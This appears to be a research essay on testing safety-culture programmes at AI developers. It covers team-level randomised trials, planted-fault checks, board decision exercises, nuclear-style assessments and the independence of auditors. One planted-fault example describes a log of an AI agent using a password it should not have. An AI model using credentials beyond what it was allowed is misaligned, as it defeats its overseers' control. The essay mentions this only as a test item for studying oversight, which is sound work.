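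Adding more teams helps much more than making teams bigger. With ρ at 0.1, 120 teams of 10 provide as much information as 632 people, whereas 60 teams of 20 provide only as much as 414. Hemming and Taljaard also recommend measuring the outcome before the programme starts, to make the comparison more precise, and getting people to agree to take part before anyone knows which group they will be in. Otherwise, the most willing teams may join only after hearing they will get the training.

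When a trial has very few groups, other events in one or two of them can distort the result. Beckel and colleagues describe a Swedish programme in which workers at three of six construction sites held structured meetings to prepare their work. Safety climate worsened at those three sites and improved at the others. But two of the three had recently had layoffs and changes of management, so it is hard to tell whether the meetings did any harm.

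### Training different shares of each team

Researchers could compare broad with narrow targeting by using a randomised saturation design. In this design, which *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) explains, they randomly choose what share of each group to treat, then randomly choose whom to treat within the group. The Honduran experiment varied the share of households in this way. In its plan, *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (2017), Shakya, Stafford and colleagues asked whether there was a share of the population beyond which the rest would follow.

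An AI developer could train 0, 25, 50 or 100% of each team in four arms of the trial, and only the research lead in a fifth. In a sixth, it would train only social referents, the people whose behaviour their teammates watch. It should train as many of them per team as in the 25% arm, or two to three people in a team of ten, so that any difference between those two arms would come from who took the course rather than how many.

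Choosing referents team by team also stops them from clustering in one part of the company. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) found that this clustering can make such programmes fail.

The trial arm for the research lead is harder to compare fairly, because the evidence from factories favours giving her feedback on how she talks to her team, whereas the engineers would take a course. Any difference in results could therefore come from the programme or the audience. The company could still use the result if it recorded how many hours of staff time each programme took.

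Researchers would measure everyone, including the untrained. If untrained engineers do better in teams where half the members took the course than in teams where nobody did, the habits have spread to them from their teammates. If trained engineers do better when all their teammates have taken the course than when only a few have, they need trained teammates to use what they learnt.

| Result | What it would favour |
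|---|---|
| Teams with 25% trained do about as well as fully trained teams, and both clearly beat untrained teams | Narrow targeting |
| Results improve in step with the share trained, and untrained teammates don't change | Broad targeting |
| Little changes at 25%, but teams with 50% trained do almost as well as fully trained ones | Training about half of each team, rather than a few people in every team |
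| Teams whose lead alone took part match fully trained teams | Starting with research leads |
| Teams with trained referents beat teams where the same number of trainees came from a draw | Choosing trainees by influence |
| No arm beats the untrained teams | A different programme, or removing obstacles that only executives control, if the trial was large enough to detect a useful effect |

The best staff to target may differ between behaviours, since Airoldi and Christakis found that practices spread further when they were easier to adopt. The trial should therefore include both easy behaviours, such as using a new reporting form, and hard ones, such as stopping a run the evening before a deadline.

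Six arms also need a lot of teams. With 60 teams of 10 people, each arm would have ten teams, and the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more between two arms. To get back to 0.3, they would need roughly 180 teams. Showing that training half of each team is as good as training everyone would take even more. If training everyone improved results by 0.4 standard deviations and training half improved them by 0.3, the researchers would need about 300 teams in each of those two arms to detect the difference. A finding of "no significant difference" in a smaller trial would not prove that training half is enough.

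A developer with 60 teams might do better to begin with three arms of 20: no one trained, only the lead trained, and everyone trained. It could then detect differences of about 0.4. This design would also have a statistical advantage, since *Causal clustering* (2023) shows that partly treated groups help measure how an effect spreads but give a more biased estimate of what happens when everyone gets the programme. Several developers could later pool their teams to test training intermediate shares of each team.

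### Outcomes that are hard to fake

Staff who have just taken a safety course know which survey answers look good, so researchers should rely mainly on behaviour that someone else can check. Each measure below has its own weakness, so a trial should use several. The people who score them shouldn't know which teams had training.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults reported | Count the separate faults that staff report | Staff may report trivial faults to look careful |
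| Planted problems caught | Plant known faults and record what share a team reports | The faults may be easier to spot than real ones, or one team may warn another |
| Time from report to action | Count the days until someone fixes the fault or explains why it can wait | Managers may close reports without fixing anything |
| Decisions changed by an objection | Record each objection, and whether it led to a delay, another test or a new plan | People may settle real objections in private, or raise easy ones for show |

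The number of reports is the easiest of these to misread. Beckel and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Nielsen and colleagues of two industrial plants that required staff to report near misses and minor incidents. At the plant whose leaders were strongly committed to safety, such reports rose while injuries that kept people off work fell. Someone who looked only at the number of reports might have thought the plant was becoming more dangerous. In a 2012 study of hospital nursing teams by Leroy and colleagues, teams with more psychological safety reported more treatment errors, unless they also gave safety high priority.

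Planting faults can help a developer tell whether a rise in reports reflects better reporting or worse safety. Suppose a team reports five real faults in a month and catches 25% of the planted ones. If it is equally good at catching real faults, about 20 existed. After a programme, it reports nine real faults and catches 60% of the planted ones, which suggests that about 15 existed. Reports rose by 80% even though the estimated number of faults fell. The estimate depends on planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones, so engineers from another team should design them to resemble past incidents.

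A planted fault might be a safety test with a tenth of its questions missing, or a log that shows an agent using a password it shouldn't have. The company should warn everyone that it sometimes plants faults, report results only for groups of teams, and keep a list of the faults so that it can remove them all before they affect a release. It should also record whether a person or an automated monitor caught each fault, so that it doesn't mistake better monitoring software for better habits among staff.

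### Testing a programme for directors

Hemming and Taljaard note that a trial that assigns groups needs at least eight of them, four in each arm, before its result can be statistically significant. There are 70 ways to pick four boards out of eight to train. If the training did nothing, the chance that the trained boards all scored above the others, or all scored below them, would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. Any less clear-cut result would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The Los Angeles Times' *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025) describes the AI Safety Index, which graded just eight developers. All eight would have to take part, and some, such as Google DeepMind, are only divisions of larger companies.

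Researchers could learn more from a scored decision exercise. Directors and executives would get a file on an imaginary model that has scored just below the company's limit on a dangerous ability. One test is missing from the file, an adviser objects to the release, and a rival plans to launch in two weeks. Before the exercise, independent experts would agree on what a careful board would do, such as notice the missing test, ask to hear from the testers, and say what evidence would change its mind. Raters would score a transcript without knowing whether the board had taken the course yet. Each board would do one exercise before the course and another afterwards. The order of the two files would be random in case one is harder.

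Directors may be braver in an exercise than when real money is at stake, so outsiders should also review real decisions. They could take a developer's last ten releases and compare the test results engineers recorded with the information directors received in board papers. They would check what objections people raised, who answered them, and whether the company met the conditions it set. Ideally, they wouldn't know how each release turned out, because a decision looks worse once people know it ended badly. Lawyers may remove signs of doubt from the minutes, so the reviewers would also have to interview people who were in the room.

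*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar. At the second of its four levels of assurance, auditors would read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff had escalated, and interview staff to see whether practice matched policy. At the third, they would follow major decisions as they were made and assess safety culture across departments. The paper roughly estimates that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. That is small compared with what a leading developer spends on computing power.

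Existing comparisons between companies rely heavily on what the companies write. For the AI Safety Index, eight experts graded developers on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' own answers. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because its framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Giving every company the same decision exercise each year would be more informative. If one company then reformed its board and improved more than the rest, the reform might be the reason, but so might a new chief executive or a recent accident.

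### What nuclear inspectors do

The expert teams that assess safety culture at nuclear sites combine several of these methods. According to Wasil and colleagues, the teams examine, among other things, training, communication, reporting systems, how well staff understand the risks, how much money and time safety gets, and how committed leaders are to safety. The main advantage of combining methods is that one kind of evidence can correct another. Suppose 90% of an AI developer's staff say in a survey that they feel free to raise concerns, but one department of 80 people hasn't logged any for a year. Interviews could then establish whether the department has no problems, doesn't know about the log, or has a manager who gets angry about reports.

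The method would need changes. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can compare what they see with established operating procedures, but AI developers have few agreed standards and change their methods every few months. Inspectors also see only how people behave in their presence. Beckel and colleagues describe a Dutch study of health care in which the presence of regulators often made staff afraid and hesitant because of possible sanctions. An assessment also doesn't show what produced a culture, so to learn whom to target, assessors would have to visit before and after a programme, and visit companies that hadn't run one.

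### Who could run the study?

A developer could run the team trial itself, since it already has the records and can decide who takes a course. But it would have an incentive to publish only a flattering result. Beckel and colleagues suspect that many companies collect just enough data to decide whether to continue a programme, and keep it private. Outside researchers should therefore analyse the data under a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. They should also publish their plan first, as Shakya and colleagues did seven years before the main Honduran results came out. The company could check the report for trade secrets, but it should have no say over the conclusions. Most of the results would be counts and delays, which reveal little about how to build a model.

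The assessors who now work inside OpenAI have terms that don't suit a study of culture. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to others, but it could still favour contented employees when choosing interviewees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that each assessor has different terms, which would make their findings hard to compare. Critics also object that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages, though such access could make staff more guarded.

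Staff's fear of speaking openly is a harder problem. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account, but staff who believe it won't trust a promise of anonymity from their employer. Outside researchers could help by keeping the raw answers and choosing interviewees at random, so that being seen with an interviewer didn't mark anyone as a critic. The company would also have to release participants in writing from any confidentiality agreement that covers what they say. The staff behind the June 2024 open letter complained that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't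 be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024).

The study also needs funding, and researchers who depend on a developer for money and access may hesitate to publish a result it dislikes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. For its third level of assurance, it calls for funding from someone other than the company under audit. A foundation or a regulator could likewise fund a culture study, though a regulator would need to promise not to punish individuals for what they say in it.

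A developer willing to run such a study may still worry that a bad result, such as its engineers missing half of the planted faults, will be used against it in a lawsuit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for good-faith safety research and audits. To persuade companies to take part, this protection would probably have to cover the company being studied as well as the researchers, without excusing a company that ignores the findings.
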